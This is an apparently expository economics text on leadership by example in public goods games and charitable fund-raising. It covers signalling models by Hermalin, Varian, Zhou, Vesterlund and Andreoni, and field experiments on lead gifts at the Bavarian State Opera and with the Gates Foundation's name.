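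To be believed, a leader with a 10% share has to supply about 0.35θ, which is about three and a half times the 0.1θ it would supply if everyone knew θ. A leader with a 60% share has to supply about 0.87θ, less than one and a half times the 0.6θ it would supply if everyone knew θ.

A leader with 10% of the stakes must go further beyond its ordinary effort to be believed than a leader with 60%, because it has more to gain by exaggerating, relative to that effort. The other members hold 90% of the stakes and do most of the work. The 10% leader's ordinary effort is also so low that a slight increase would be almost no burden, so it would do little to convince the others. The 60% leader has less work to gain from the others and already works at a level where further effort is a heavy burden.

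Followers therefore need to know the leader's stake to interpret the signal. If a leader with a 10% share exerts 3.5 units of effort, followers should infer that θ is about 10. If the leader has a 60% share, the same effort implies that θ is only about 4.

The formula also shows who should lead. Suppose a group's three members have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and only one of them learns θ and moves first. The table gives efforts as multiples of θ and payoffs as multiples of θ². If everyone knew θ, the total effort would be 1 and the group's payoff 0.77.

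| Leader's share | Leader's effort | Total effort | Group's payoff | Leader's payoff | Its payoff if everyone knew θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.255 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.382 | 0.420 |

The group's payoff is highest when the member with the smallest stake leads. This member would otherwise do very little, and its first units of effort are not very burdensome. The 60% member already works fairly hard, so extra effort from it brings a smaller net gain. Total effort is highest when the 30% member leads instead.

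By leading, the 10% member gives up about a third of the payoff it would have if everyone knew θ, while the 60% member gives up about a tenth. The small member also has less reason to find out θ. In Zhou's model, the leader's payoff before the cost of research is *k*²θ²/2, so a better survey is worth about six times as much to the 60% member as to the 10% member. The small member, which would be the most useful informed leader, may therefore be the least likely to commission a survey.

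Some groups, such as business partnerships, can choose how to divide the proceeds. According to Zhou, Hermalin worked out the best division for a team of any size and found that all followers should receive equal shares. With the costs used here, the leader's best share is a third in a team of two and about 21.5% in a team of three, both less than an equal share. The leader already has a reason to work harder than its share would suggest, so giving part of that share to the followers does more good. In a team of seven or more, the leader should receive more than an equal share, because an equal share would be so small that a slight increase would greatly raise the leader's effort.

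A partnership that can observe something about each partner's effort may not need its leader to set an example. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a profit-sharing rule, based for instance on an imperfect ranking of those efforts, that solves both the free-riding problem and the leader's problem of being believed. But members have to agree to the rule in advance, and neighbours along a river may have no such contract.

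### Followers who learn only part of the truth

A single leader's example does little for a large group. With 100 equal members, the leader works about ten times as hard as it would if everyone knew θ, but this raises the group's payoff only from about 1θ² to about 1.08θ². Efficient effort would yield 50θ². The gain is small because each follower, even knowing exactly what their work is worth, receives only a hundredth of that value.

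Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, show that followers may do much better if they learn less of what the leader knows. In their model, the leader's action reveals only part of that information, and the group can reach the efficient outcome even though every member has a reason to free ride.

In a small example, each of the three firms now either joins the dredging or stays out. Joining costs 1 and produces a benefit of θ, which the three share equally. θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. The group gains from a firm joining whenever θ is above 1. But if everyone knew θ, a firm would join only if θ was above 3, because it receives only a third of the benefit.

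Now suppose that only the refinery knows θ and that the others will do whatever it does. If it joins, the group produces 3θ, of which the refinery receives θ. It therefore joins whenever θ is above 1, which is exactly when the group would want it to. When the others see it join, they learn only that θ is between 1 and 6, with an average of 3.5. Each then expects to receive about 1.17 from its own contribution, which costs 1, so it is in their interest to follow the refinery.

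If θ were 2, each follower would regret joining, since its own contribution would have brought it only 0.67. It joins because it can't tell whether θ is 2 or 5. If the refinery published the survey, the followers would stay out whenever θ was between 1 and 3, and the group would lose the gains from their joining. Not knowing θ doesn't hurt the followers overall. When θ is 2, each earns 1 if all three join and nothing if they all stay out.

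This arrangement works only if the average value that followers infer is high enough, and larger groups need a higher average. If a fourth firm were added and the income divided four ways, the refinery would still join whenever θ was above 1, so followers would still expect 3.5. But a quarter of 3.5 is less than 1, so following every time would no longer be profitable for them.

*Leadership based on asymmetric information* (Komai and Stegeman, 2010) uses a more general model and finds that a leader's credibility is more likely to fail in a large organisation. Followers then ignore the leader, and the results are very inefficient. The experiment in *Leadership and group size* (Komai and Grossman, 2009) also found that followers refused to follow more often in larger groups.

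One of Komai and Stegeman's remedies is to appoint a leader with a high cost of cooperating. In the four-firm example, a refinery with a cost of 2.5 would join only when θ was above 2.5. Followers who saw it join would expect θ to average 4.25, and a quarter of that covers their cost of 1. But nobody would join when θ was between 1 and 2.5, even though the followers' work would be worth doing. Komai and Stegeman find that having several leaders can also restore credibility. One likely reason is that each leader has fewer followers to bring along, and so joins only when θ is higher.

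A large stake can undermine a leader for the same reason. In the example with three firms, if the leader receives half the income and the other two a quarter each, the leader joins whenever θ is above 0.67. When it joins, the followers therefore infer that θ is 3.33 on average. A quarter of that doesn't cover their cost, so they have no reason to follow every time. If the leader receives only 20%, it joins only when θ is above 1.67. The followers then infer an average of 3.83 and receive 40% each, so they join. They follow partly because the leader joins only at a higher θ and partly because their own shares are larger.

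*An Economic Theory of Leadership* makes a similar point about members who differ in how burdensome they find cooperating. A group should sometimes promote a less cooperative member to leader, meaning someone lazy or busy rather than disagreeable, because the others learn little from an enthusiast who joins everything.

The argument for partial revelation also assumes that followers have little information of their own. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, study followers who each receive a private estimate of θ. In their model, a member who joins earns θ plus the fraction of the others who join, minus 1. If θ is 0.4, joining is worthwhile only if at least 60% of the others join. Members therefore hold back because they don't want to join alone, not because they want to free ride.

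When the followers' estimates are imprecise, they rely on the leader and the efficient outcome follows. When the estimates are precise, a follower may give the leader's action less weight and worry about what the other followers have concluded. The leader may foresee this and stay out, even though it knows joining would be best for everyone. This suggests that a leader's advantage depends on how much more it knows than the others, although the result is about coordination and does not show that well-informed followers would undermine every kind of leadership.

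### Passing the example down a line

Zhou also asks whether everyone should watch the same leader. In the three-member game, the followers who watch the leader have nobody to convince, so they exert only the effort their own shares justify. Zhou's alternative is a chain in which the first member knows θ, the second sees only the first member's effort, and the third sees only the second's.

The second member now has to work harder to convince the third, and supplies about 0.54θ, compared with 0.33θ when both followers watch the leader. This gives the first member more reason to impress the second, so the first member's effort rises from 0.67θ to about 0.73θ. The third member has nobody to persuade and supplies 0.33θ. The group's payoff rises from θ² to about 1.136θ².

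The third member must not see what the first one did. If it could, it would infer θ directly, and the second member would have no reason to work harder than its own share justified, which would lower the group's payoff. The leader also prefers the chain, because it earns about 0.267θ², compared with 0.222θ² when both followers see its effort.

Zhou proves that a chain is the best structure for a team of any size if the members can divide the proceeds optimally. For three members, the best shares are about 20%, 27% and 53%, with the leader receiving the least. These shares raise the group's payoff to about 1.19θ². Even with equal shares, a chain of any length achieves at least 42% of the efficient payoff. For 100 members, that is more than 20θ², whereas a group in which everyone else watches a single leader achieves about 1.08θ².

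Two informed leaders don't reliably do better than one. If a single follower sees both leaders' efforts and believes whichever implies the lower θ, the group's payoff can be anywhere from 5θ²/6 to about 1.07θ². Each leader may put in the extra effort because the other does, or neither may.

The chain is hard to use in practice because each member has to infer θ exactly from one neighbour's effort. Anyone who misjudged that neighbour's costs or stake would pass the mistake to everyone further along. A long chain is also slow, and members would have to be kept from finding out what happened earlier. Zhou suggests that a charity could ask donors one at a time and conceal the full history of gifts, but fund-raisers often publicise a large first gift from a wealthy donor.

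### Why this does not contradict Varian

Hermalin's leader gets followers to do more by contributing more, while Varian's does so by contributing less. In Varian's game, one member's contribution can replace another's, but in Hermalin's, each load of silt removed is worth θ regardless of how many loads the others remove. Zhou points out that the order of moves in Hermalin's game would make no difference if everyone knew θ. The leader's effort there influences followers only through what they infer from it about θ, whereas Varian's followers already know what the good is worth to them.

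Both results fit Romano and Yildirim's rule, under which the follower's response determines whether a leader gives more or less than in simultaneous play.

A real group may contain both kinds of response. Suppose the boatyard's owner thinks the flood wall should have four courses, then sees the refinery, which employs a hydrologist, pay for three. An owner who learns nothing from this adds one course. An owner who decides the river is dangerous enough to need six adds three, still one fewer than the boatyard would have built alone on its original estimate. The refinery's payment raises the boatyard's contribution above four only if it persuades the owner that the wall should have more than seven courses. In general, a leader's contribution gets a follower to give more only if it raises the follower's estimate of the total needed by more than the leader has already supplied.

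The refinery's knowledge also makes Varian's free ride riskier, because the neighbours may take a refusal to pay as a sign that they don't need the wall. If the refinery pays for nothing, the boatyard's owner may conclude that the hydrologist isn't worried and build fewer than four courses.

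## Why do fund-raisers start with the richest donor, and does it work?

A university that wants a new library usually asks its richest likely donor first, and announces that gift before asking anyone else. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) quotes a standard American handbook that recommends this approach and a lead gift of at least a tenth of the goal. In Varian's model this is poor advice, because announcing the first gift can lower the total but can't raise it.

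Fund-raisers evidently disagree, and some evidence supports them. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, cites a study by Silverman and colleagues of a 20-hour telethon that switched between formats about every 15 minutes. Viewers gave $771 an hour when presenters read out names and amounts, compared with $412 and $312 in the two formats without announcements. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers often departed from the schedule, and in the last three hours they read out more pledges because they had noticed that it worked.

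Part of the puzzle disappears if the first donor can give again, since the first mover then has no advantage, and Vesterlund doubts that any charity would turn down a second cheque. This explains why announcing gifts does no harm, but not why charities do it. A charity could satisfy any wish for recognition by publishing every name after the campaign, so recognition alone doesn't explain announcing gifts earlier. Charities also try to talk donors out of anonymity, which suggests that they expect a public gift to influence other people.

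### What a first gift can reveal

Vesterlund's explanation is that later donors don't know how good the charity is and take a large first gift as evidence of its quality. The logic resembles Hermalin's, except that the first donor has to pay to become informed and one donor's gift can replace another's.

The model has two donors with equal incomes, say 100 each. The charity is either good or worthless, with equal probability, and only the fund-raiser knows which. A donor who keeps *x* when the charity raises *G* has a payoff of √*x* + √*G* if the charity is good, and √*x* if it is worthless. The first donor can pay to find out which it is, but the second can't see whether the first has done so. The second donor sees the first gift and responds, and the first donor may then give more.

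A donor who knows that the charity is good gives until what they have left equals the total raised. If both donors know, each gives 33.3 out of 100. A donor who thinks the charity is equally likely to be good or bad stops when what they have left is still four times the total, so two such donors give only 11.1 each.

Now suppose the first donor has checked and found that the charity is good. A gift of 33.3 would not prove it, because a first donor who had not checked could gain by bluffing. Giving 33.3 would convince the second donor to do the same, and the bluffer's expected payoff would be 12.2, compared with 11.8 from honestly giving 11.1. Bluffing stops being worthwhile at a gift of about 43, so an informed first donor gives that much.

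| What the donors know about a good charity | First gift | Second gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows that it is good | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Both know | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| The first donor checks, and the charity announces the gift | 43 | 28.5 | 71.5 |

The second donor gives far more than an uninformed donor would, but less than one who had known the charity's quality from the start. Compared with the case where both donors know the quality, the first gives 9.7 more and the second responds by giving only 4.8 less, so the total rises above 66.7.

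If the first donor checks a charity and finds it worthless, they give nothing, and neither does anyone else. The charity could not avoid this by refusing to announce the first gift, because the other donors would take the refusal as a bad sign. Donors give about 36 on average across good and worthless charities when the first donor checks, compared with 22 when nobody does.

A good charity gains from the announcement only if checking costs the first donor less than about 19% of their income. Above that, nobody checks and the announcement makes no difference. If checking costs less than 5%, there is also an equilibrium in which good charities keep the first gift secret. The first donor checks anyway, the second relies on this and gives nothing, and a good charity raises just under 50. Vesterlund thinks this outcome is less likely because a good charity raises more by announcing the first gift.

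The charity must also report the first gift truthfully, and the first donor must be free to give again. Vesterlund notes that if the first donor could commit to giving only once, the charity would often do better by announcing nothing. So uncertainty about quality is not enough by itself to overturn Varian's result.

Vesterlund only sketches what happens when donors differ. A good charity raises the most when the richest donor, or the one who cares most about the cause, gives first. A worthless charity then has to ask the same person first, since asking anyone else would reveal that it is worthless. Varian advised the opposite, letting the less keen member lead.

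### Why the richest donor agrees to go first

In the example, the first donor ends up with 57 minus the cost of checking, and the second with 71.5. Both enjoy the same charity, so each would rather be second. Andreoni asks which of them goes first.

In Andreoni's model any donor can pay to inspect the charity, which may be worthless, modest or excellent. A leader who finds that it is modest might pretend that it is excellent so that others give more, whereas Vesterlund's first donor might pretend to have checked. Suppose a modest charity is worth half as much as an excellent one, so that the payoff is √*x* + ½√*G*. A leader who finds a modest charity then faces the same calculation as the ignorant donor above. If we ignore the cost of inspection, a leader who finds an excellent charity must again give 43 instead of 33.3 to be believed.

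Everyone would like somebody else to inspect the plans and make the large gift, and Andreoni treats the result as a waiting game. Suppose a town could use a new swimming pool only until a redevelopment in ten years. Inspecting the plans and making the gift is as bad as losing two years of swimming for the richest donor, and five years for the next richest.

Once five years have passed, the second donor will never give first, because too little swimming remains to justify it. The richest donor still would, and with nobody left to wait for, would give at once. The second donor can foresee this and so waits at any earlier date, since waiting for the richest donor means missing less than five years of swimming. The richest donor can foresee that too, and gives on the first day.

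Andreoni expects the richest donor to lead because giving up a particular sum matters least to them. In the model, any leader must give away everything they have above a certain amount to be believed. That amount is the same for every leader, so the richest must give the most. The total raised is the same whoever leads at a given date, so the charity gains nothing from the richest donor's wealth as such. In Vesterlund's sketch, however, the charity raises more by asking the richest donor first.

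The richest donor gives immediately only if everyone knows how much an inspection would cost each of the others. If those costs are private, rich donors wait to see whether someone else will go first, which delays the project. A fund-raiser can shorten the delay by bringing a few of them together to share the cost of an inspection, which may be why several donors often announce a lead gift jointly.

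Followers still free ride. When there are many of them, total giving is almost the same as if everyone had known the project's quality, so the leader's extra money mostly saves the followers money. In Andreoni's example, the leader's signal costs $10 per follower, an inspection costs one cent, and each follower cuts their own gift by almost $10. If the leader offered to pay for everyone's inspection instead, followers would refuse, because the leader has to make the large gift only while they don't know the project's quality.

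Tax subsidies for lead gifts could make those gifts less convincing, even though they do more good than ordinary ones. Followers believe the leader because the gift is a sacrifice, and a subsidy reduces the sacrifice. Andreoni suggests that governments and foundations could instead act as lead donors themselves, through selective grants. Their grants can also be credible because they have other uses for the money.

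Followers must also trust that the leader will pay. Charities usually ask for a legally binding pledge, and some have successfully sued donors who backed out. Some foundations make their lead gifts conditional on others giving a set amount, but the condition may have little effect. According to Andreoni, the Kresge Foundation withdrew less than 1% of the nearly $108 million it had pledged conditionally in 2000.

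### Copying a donor with status

Rich donors are often prominent, and others may copy them for that reason alone. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010) tested this with a game in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*. In each round, two players each chose between keeping $1 and giving it up so that both received 75 cents. Everyone knew these payoffs, so the leader had nothing to reveal. A player who gives loses 25 cents, so a purely self-interested follower never gives.

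In their model, people like to support the same cause as someone of higher status and dislike supporting the same cause as someone of lower status. With these payoffs, a low-status follower copies a high-status leader if the association is worth more than 25 cents to them. A leader who expects this gives if they would pay less than 50 cents to avoid the association. If the low-status player leads, the high-status player has no reason to follow, and nobody gives.

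The experimenters created the status difference by awarding stars after a trivia quiz. The 96 participants in Pittsburgh took the quiz in sessions of 12, and six people in each session received stars. In half of the sessions the stars went to those with the highest answers to one question, and in the other half to those with the lowest. The starred players came to the front to applause and received a ribbon and a shiny black folder with a gold star, while the others got plain yellow folders. Each starred player then played 12 rounds with changing partners from among the players without stars. The starred players led in four sessions and followed in the other four.

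| | High-status leader | Low-status leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gives | 55% | 33% |
| Follower gives after the leader gives | 45% | 30% |
| Follower gives after the leader keeps the dollar | 6% | 5% |
| Gifts per pair in each round (maximum 2) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Leader's earnings over 12 rounds | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Follower's earnings over 12 rounds | $16.10 | $14.60 |

Pairs gave 80% more when the high-status player led. About 60% of the increase came from the leaders' own gifts and the rest from the followers. Followers copied high-status leaders 45% of the time and low-status leaders 30% of the time, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the increase in total giving. With only eight sessions to compare, its one-sided *p*-value is 0.08.

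Followers copied low-status leaders at almost the same rate as leaders in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and no status difference. In that experiment, followers copied the leader's gift 33% of the time. High status helped, and low status seems to have done no harm.

Giving paid off narrowly for high-status leaders, but not for low-status ones. A leader gains from giving if it raises the chance that the follower gives by more than 33 percentage points, and the increase was 39 points for high-status leaders and 25 for low-status ones. The model had predicted that high-status players would volunteer to go first, but they had no financial reason to, since they earned $12.80 when they led and $14.60 when they followed. Kumru and Vesterlund point out that leading could become worthwhile if one prominent donor had several followers.

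### A large gift to an opera house

The experiment shows that prestige can affect giving even when donors learn nothing about quality, but it does not show how much prestige or information about quality matters to real donors. In June 2006, the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to 25,000 people who had bought tickets in the past year, asking them to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. The recipients did not know they were part of an experiment. Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015), in *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, randomly assigned them to six versions of the letter, which differed in a single paragraph, and analysed the responses of 22,512 recipients.

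One version mentioned no lead donor. Another announced that an anonymous donor had given €60,000. The other four described different ways in which this donor would use up to €60,000 to match other people's gifts.

| Version of the letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Given per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | 3.7% | €74 | €2.79 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 |
| 50 cents added to each euro | 4.2% | €101 | €4.19 |
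| One euro added to each euro | 4.2% | €92 | €3.84 |
| One euro added to each euro, for gifts above €50 | 4.3% | €98 | €4.18 |
| €20 added to any gift | 4.7% | €69 | €3.27 |

The figures leave out the matching money. The lead gift raised the average donation by almost 80%. A lower price of giving can't explain this, because a euro given was worth a euro to the project in the first two versions. The donor's fame can't explain it either, since nobody knew who the donor was.

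Quality remains a possible explanation, but good news about the workshops should also have persuaded some people to give who would otherwise have given nothing, and the share who gave didn't rise. Huck and colleagues suggest that people on the verge of giving may respond less to a lead donor than those who would have given generously anyway. The experiment could also have missed a moderate rise because so few people replied. The mention of €60,000 may instead have changed people's idea of a respectable gift without changing their opinion of the workshops.

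Matching makes giving cheaper. Under a one-for-one match, a donor who wants the project to receive €100 has to pay only €50. Donors kept part of this discount, and their average gift fell from €132 under the plain announcement to €92 under the one-for-one match. The project received about €185 per donor with the match, but half of that came from money the lead donor was willing to give anyway. The opera house was better off taking the €60,000 and announcing it than using it to match gifts.

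The case against matching is less certain than the table suggests. All four schemes brought in less per letter than the plain announcement, but chance could easily account for three of the differences, and the evidence on the €20 scheme is only suggestive. Huck and colleagues also fitted a model of donors' preferences to the data and used it to predict the results of other schemes, including much more generous matches. None was predicted to raise more than the plain announcement.

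A year later, Huck and colleagues tested whether the lead donor's identity mattered. The opera house wrote to about 2,000 new people about a lead gift of €12,000. Half of the letters described the donor as anonymous, and the other half identified the donor as a member of the opera's highest circle of patrons. The response rate was 1.5% for the anonymous version and 1.3% for the other, with average gifts of €102 and €113. These averages come from only about 15 and 13 donors, so even a substantial effect of identity could have gone unnoticed. Response rates were also well below the previous year's 3.5%. They take the results as a tentative sign that the size of a lead gift matters more than who made it, but the two mailings went to different people in different years.

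### The name of the Gates Foundation

Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, ran a much larger experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build up farms and businesses. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 Americans who had never given to it. Every letter offered the same match of two dollars for each dollar given. Half the letters said the matching money came from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and half said it came from an anonymous donor.

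Over the next three months, 1.06% of those who saw the foundation's name gave, compared with 0.84% of the others. TechnoServe raised 44 cents per letter from the first group and 31 cents from the second. This 42% increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and apart from the name, both groups received the same offer.

So who made the lead gift can matter. It is harder to tell whether people took the name as evidence that TechnoServe was a good charity or just liked the idea of giving alongside Bill Gates. To find out, Karlan and List looked at the recipients' earlier giving. TechnoServe had rented their addresses from other charities, including two anti-poverty organisations that the foundation had also supported. The name raised the share who gave by about half a percentage point among people from those two lists. The increase among the rest was about a tenth of a point, which could be chance.

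In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans, 43% of those who gave to international anti-poverty charities said they could name causes the foundation supports, compared with 28% of other people. Karlan and List infer that the foundation's name worked best on people who knew it chooses its grants carefully. That is plausible, but these donors may also admire the foundation more, which would produce the same pattern.

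The effect also lasted. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, an earlier version of the same paper, Karlan and List (2012) treated this as evidence for the quality explanation, reasoning that a wish to imitate a celebrity would soon fade but a good opinion of a charity would not. The 2020 version is more cautious. People who gave once went onto TechnoServe's own mailing list and received further requests, which alone could have sustained the difference.

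A second mailing avoids that problem, because it went to 51,971 people who had given to TechnoServe before and continued to hear from it. Half received the Gates matching offer and the rest received no matching offer. The offer raised the share who gave from 0.47% to 0.86%. In the year or so after the match ended, 0.45% of those who had received the offer gave, compared with 0.23% of the others. Gifts were no longer being matched for either group, so the discount can't directly explain the later difference. But the offer had combined a famous name with a discount, and either might have started a habit of giving.

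Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, removed the discount. In December 2017, it showed visitors a link to a list of charities that fight child malnutrition. Some saw the list described as the Gates Foundation's selection, and others saw the same list without that description. The foundation's name more than doubled the money raised per visitor, from 0.7 to 1.6 cents, but didn't increase the share who gave. Only about 80 of the more than one million visitors donated, so a few large gifts could have produced the difference.

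In their most direct test, Karlan and List asked nearly 1,000 Americans in 2020 what they thought of TechnoServe, without asking for money. Some read that the Gates Foundation was one of the charity's largest donors, some that an anonymous donor was, and some neither. The foundation's name raised the share who rated the charity "very good" or "excellent" by about seven percentage points, from 27%, though the average rating on the five-point scale barely moved. Mentioning an anonymous donor did not raise the share of high ratings. Half of those who read about a large donor also read that the donor's staff had studied TechnoServe's costs and benefits before giving. The foundation's name raised the share of high ratings by about nine points without this statement and six points with it, although the statement might have been expected to strengthen the effect if people valued the name because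 it implied careful checking.

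## What else can make an early contribution draw in others?

A first gift can draw in others even when it gives them no new information. It may make a project feasible for them, make their own work more useful, or leave them uncomfortable about doing less than the leader. A leader can also promise to pay only if the others pay too.

### Projects with a minimum size

Suppose the refinery, the boatyard and the bakery want a bridge that costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of them. An unfinished bridge is worth nothing, and the builder gives no refunds. If the other two give nothing, a firm would have to pay 10 for a bridge worth 6 to it, so it gives nothing either. All three giving nothing is therefore an equilibrium, even though together they would gain 8 from the bridge. In other equilibria they build it, for example with each paying a third of the cost.

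Andreoni showed in 1998 that a first gift, or seed money, can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody gives. Suppose the refinery pays 5 of the bridge's cost of 10 before its neighbours decide. The bridge is worth 6 to each neighbour, so either would rather pay the remaining 5 than go without it. The refinery could even pay just over 4, since that would leave less than 6 to pay.

This doesn't guarantee success, because the boatyard and the bakery would each like the other to pay. If the refinery has paid 5 and they decide simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which each pays the remaining 5 with a probability of one in six, and the project fails 69% of the time. Deciding in turn solves this, but if all three firms do so, the refinery can go first and pay nothing, because the second firm will pay just over 4 to get the third to pay the rest.

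Unequal benefits can make the bad equilibrium easier to escape. Suppose the bridge is worth 9 to the refinery, 6 to the boatyard and 3 to the bakery. The bakery needs to pay only just over 1 if it leads, because the refinery would then finish the bridge alone, while the refinery must pay just over 4 if it leads. If the bridge were worth more than 10 to the refinery, nobody would need seed money. Unequal wealth can have the opposite effect, since a member who values the bridge at 9 but has only 3 to spend can't finish it.

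In *Seeds to Succeed*, Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) tested Andreoni's idea on pairs of students in Pittsburgh. Each student could give up to 10 units, and every unit paid both students 50 cents if the pair's total reached a minimum. The first three units cost the giver 40 cents each, the next four 70 cents each and the rest $1.10 each. With a minimum of six, a student acting alone would have paid $3.30 to get back $3, so both giving nothing was an equilibrium. Both giving three was also an equilibrium. If they chose in turn, a self-interested first mover would give one unit and leave the second to give five. Giving seed money in this model can therefore be a form of free riding, since the leader pays 40 cents and the follower pays $2.60.

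With that minimum, the students didn't need a leader. Pairs reached it more than 80% of the time whether they chose in turn or simultaneously, because many students who couldn't see their partner's choice gave enough to reach it alone. Students who chose in turn gave almost one unit less each and earned about 4% less than those who chose simultaneously. When Bracha and colleagues raised the minimum to eight, reaching it alone became too expensive, and a third of simultaneous contributions were zero. Pairs who chose in turn reached the higher minimum much more often than pairs who chose simultaneously, and earned much more.

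Evidence from real donors is harder to interpret. Bracha and colleagues describe a mailing by List and Lucking-Reiley that asked people to help buy $3,000 computers. Contributions rose about sixfold when the letter said 67% of the price, rather than 10%, had already been raised. Donors may have found the goal more achievable, but they may also have taken the larger sum as a sign that the cause was good.

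A rich first mover can also help a group agree on which project to fund. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) reports an experiment in Venice with 360 participants. One member of each group received 76 tokens and the other three received 48 each. The group could choose among 12 projects, but a project paid out only if it received 132 tokens, which required at least three contributors. The rich member had one favourite project. In half of the groups, the other three members shared a different favourite, while in the rest they had three equally good ones to choose from.

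| How often groups funded a project | Others share one favourite | Others have three favourites |
|---|---|---|
| All choose simultaneously | 59% | 48% |
| Rich member first | 71% | 76% |
| Rich member last | 79% | 63% |

When the others favoured three different projects, the rich member's early contribution gave them one to support together, usually the rich member's own favourite. When they already agreed, groups seem to have done slightly better if the rich member went last and made up the shortfall, but with 15 groups in each version, the difference between 71% and 79% could easily be due to chance.

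Rich members did not use the first move to give less. When the others had three favourites, a rich member gave about 61 tokens to a successful project whether they went first or last, while each of the others gave about 30. But the groups stayed together for 12 rounds, so a rich member who gave too little could expect the others to respond in the next round.

### Efforts that reinforce each other

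Varian's leader gives less because the follower will make up part of the difference. But if one member's work makes the other's more valuable, a follower who sees the leader do little has reason to do little as well. Hattori and Yamada (2019), in *Effective Leadership Selection in Complementary Teams*, add this kind of synergy to a model of two members who share what they produce. In a simple case, their efforts *g*₁ and *g*₂ produce

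*G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₁*g*₂.

Each member receives half of *G* and bears a cost of half the square of its own effort. The follower gains ½(1 + *g*₁) from an extra unit of effort, and it chooses that same amount of effort because its marginal cost equals its effort. Each extra unit of effort by the leader therefore raises the follower's effort by half a unit.

If the members choose simultaneously, each supplies 1. They produce 3, and each earns 1 after costs. A leader who anticipates the follower's response has a payoff of

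*g*₁/2 + (1 + *g*₁)²/4 − *g*₁²/2,

which is highest when *g*₁ is 2. The follower then supplies 1.5, and together they produce 6.5. The leader earns 1.25 and the follower about 2.13, so both are better off than before.

The follower gains more than the leader, so each member would rather follow, whereas members in Varian's model would pay to go first. This preference for following can leave the group without a leader. In one of Hattori and Yamada's numerical examples, members who decide independently whether to lead choose their efforts simultaneously about 73% of the time. One remedy is for the follower to pay the leader. In the case above, a payment of 0.44 would make the two roles equally attractive.

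The model also implies that when members' costs differ, the one who finds effort more costly should lead. Suppose effort costs one member twice as much as the other. They produce 1.45 if they choose simultaneously, 2.00 if the low-cost member leads and 2.06 if the high-cost member leads. The low-cost member is the better follower because it responds more strongly to the leader's effort. In this example, though, having either member lead raises output far more than switching from one leader to the other.

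### Followers who dislike unequal effort

Followers may also work harder because they feel bad about doing less than the leader. Huck and Rey Biel (2005), in *Endogenous leadership in teams*, model two members who share their output equally. Member *i* supplies effort *x*ᵢ and has productivity *k*ᵢ, and its payoff is

*k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ − *x*ᵢ²/2 − (*b*ᵢ/2)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)².

The last term is the discomfort of working more or less than the other member, and *b*ᵢ measures how strongly member *i* feels it. Someone with a *b* of zero supplies *k*ᵢ whatever the other does. In general, the best response to an effort of *x*ⱼ is

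(*k*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)/(1 + *b*ᵢ),

a weighted average of the effort a member would otherwise choose and the effort it sees. A leader can therefore pull a follower upwards by working harder. The table shows a team with productivities of 6 and 3, in which both members have a *b* of 1.

| Who moves first | Effort of more productive member | Effort of less productive member | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 4 | 84 |
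| More productive member | 6.6 | 4.8 | 108 |
| Less productive member | 6 | 6 | 108 |

Huck and Rey-Biel conclude that output is highest when the least productive member leads. They reason that this member has two motives to work harder, to get closer to the partner's effort and to raise it. A more productive leader has only the second motive, and a dislike of working more than the partner holds them back.

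But by their own equations, output is the same whichever member leads, provided both dislike unequal effort to the same degree. The less productive member raises its effort more when it leads, from 4 to 6, but each unit of its effort produces less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Their proof keeps the leader's productivity fixed and makes the follower more productive. This increases the benefit of having a leader, but it compares two different teams rather than different leaders of the same team.

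In this example, who leads changes how the members divide the work. If we ignore discomfort, each member earns 36 when the less productive one leads. When the more productive member leads, that member earns about 32 and the other earns about 42.

If two members are equally productive but one cares more about matching the other's effort, the team produces more when the more independent member leads, because the other will follow more closely. This may be hard to arrange if nobody knows which member is which. Huck and Rey-Biel find an equilibrium in which members who dislike unequal effort contribute first and independent ones wait. The team gains nothing from this order because an independent follower ignores the example.

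Other models assume that people dislike unequal earnings rather than unequal effort. Huck and Rey Biel point out that the two are closely related in their model, where members share the output equally and whoever works harder earns less. With unequal wealth, the two dislikes can lead to different choices. Suppose a leader has 30 tokens and a follower has 10, and every token given pays each of them half a token. If the leader gives 15, a follower who dislikes unequal contributions feels some pressure to give. But the leader still has 15 tokens left and the follower has 10, so a follower who wants equal earnings has no reason to give anything until the leader has given more than 20. Even then, giving a token costs the follower half a token, so the follower gives only if closing a one-token gap in earnings is worth more than that.

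Concern for the leader's welfare needn't produce imitation either. In Varian's game with values of 10 and 5, a follower who counts half of the leader's benefit as its own would give 10 instead of 5 if the leader gave nothing. The total is higher than with a selfish follower, but the leader has even more reason to free ride.

### Paying on condition that others pay

A leader can also offer to pay part of the cost of other people's contributions. Suppose two members in Varian's logarithmic example both have a value of 10, and each gives 5. One could instead stop giving and offer to pay 1% of the other's cost. The other then faces a price of 0.99 per unit, so it wants slightly more than 10 units, and it contributes all of them because its partner has stopped. The offer costs the first member about 0.10, compared with the 5 it gave before.

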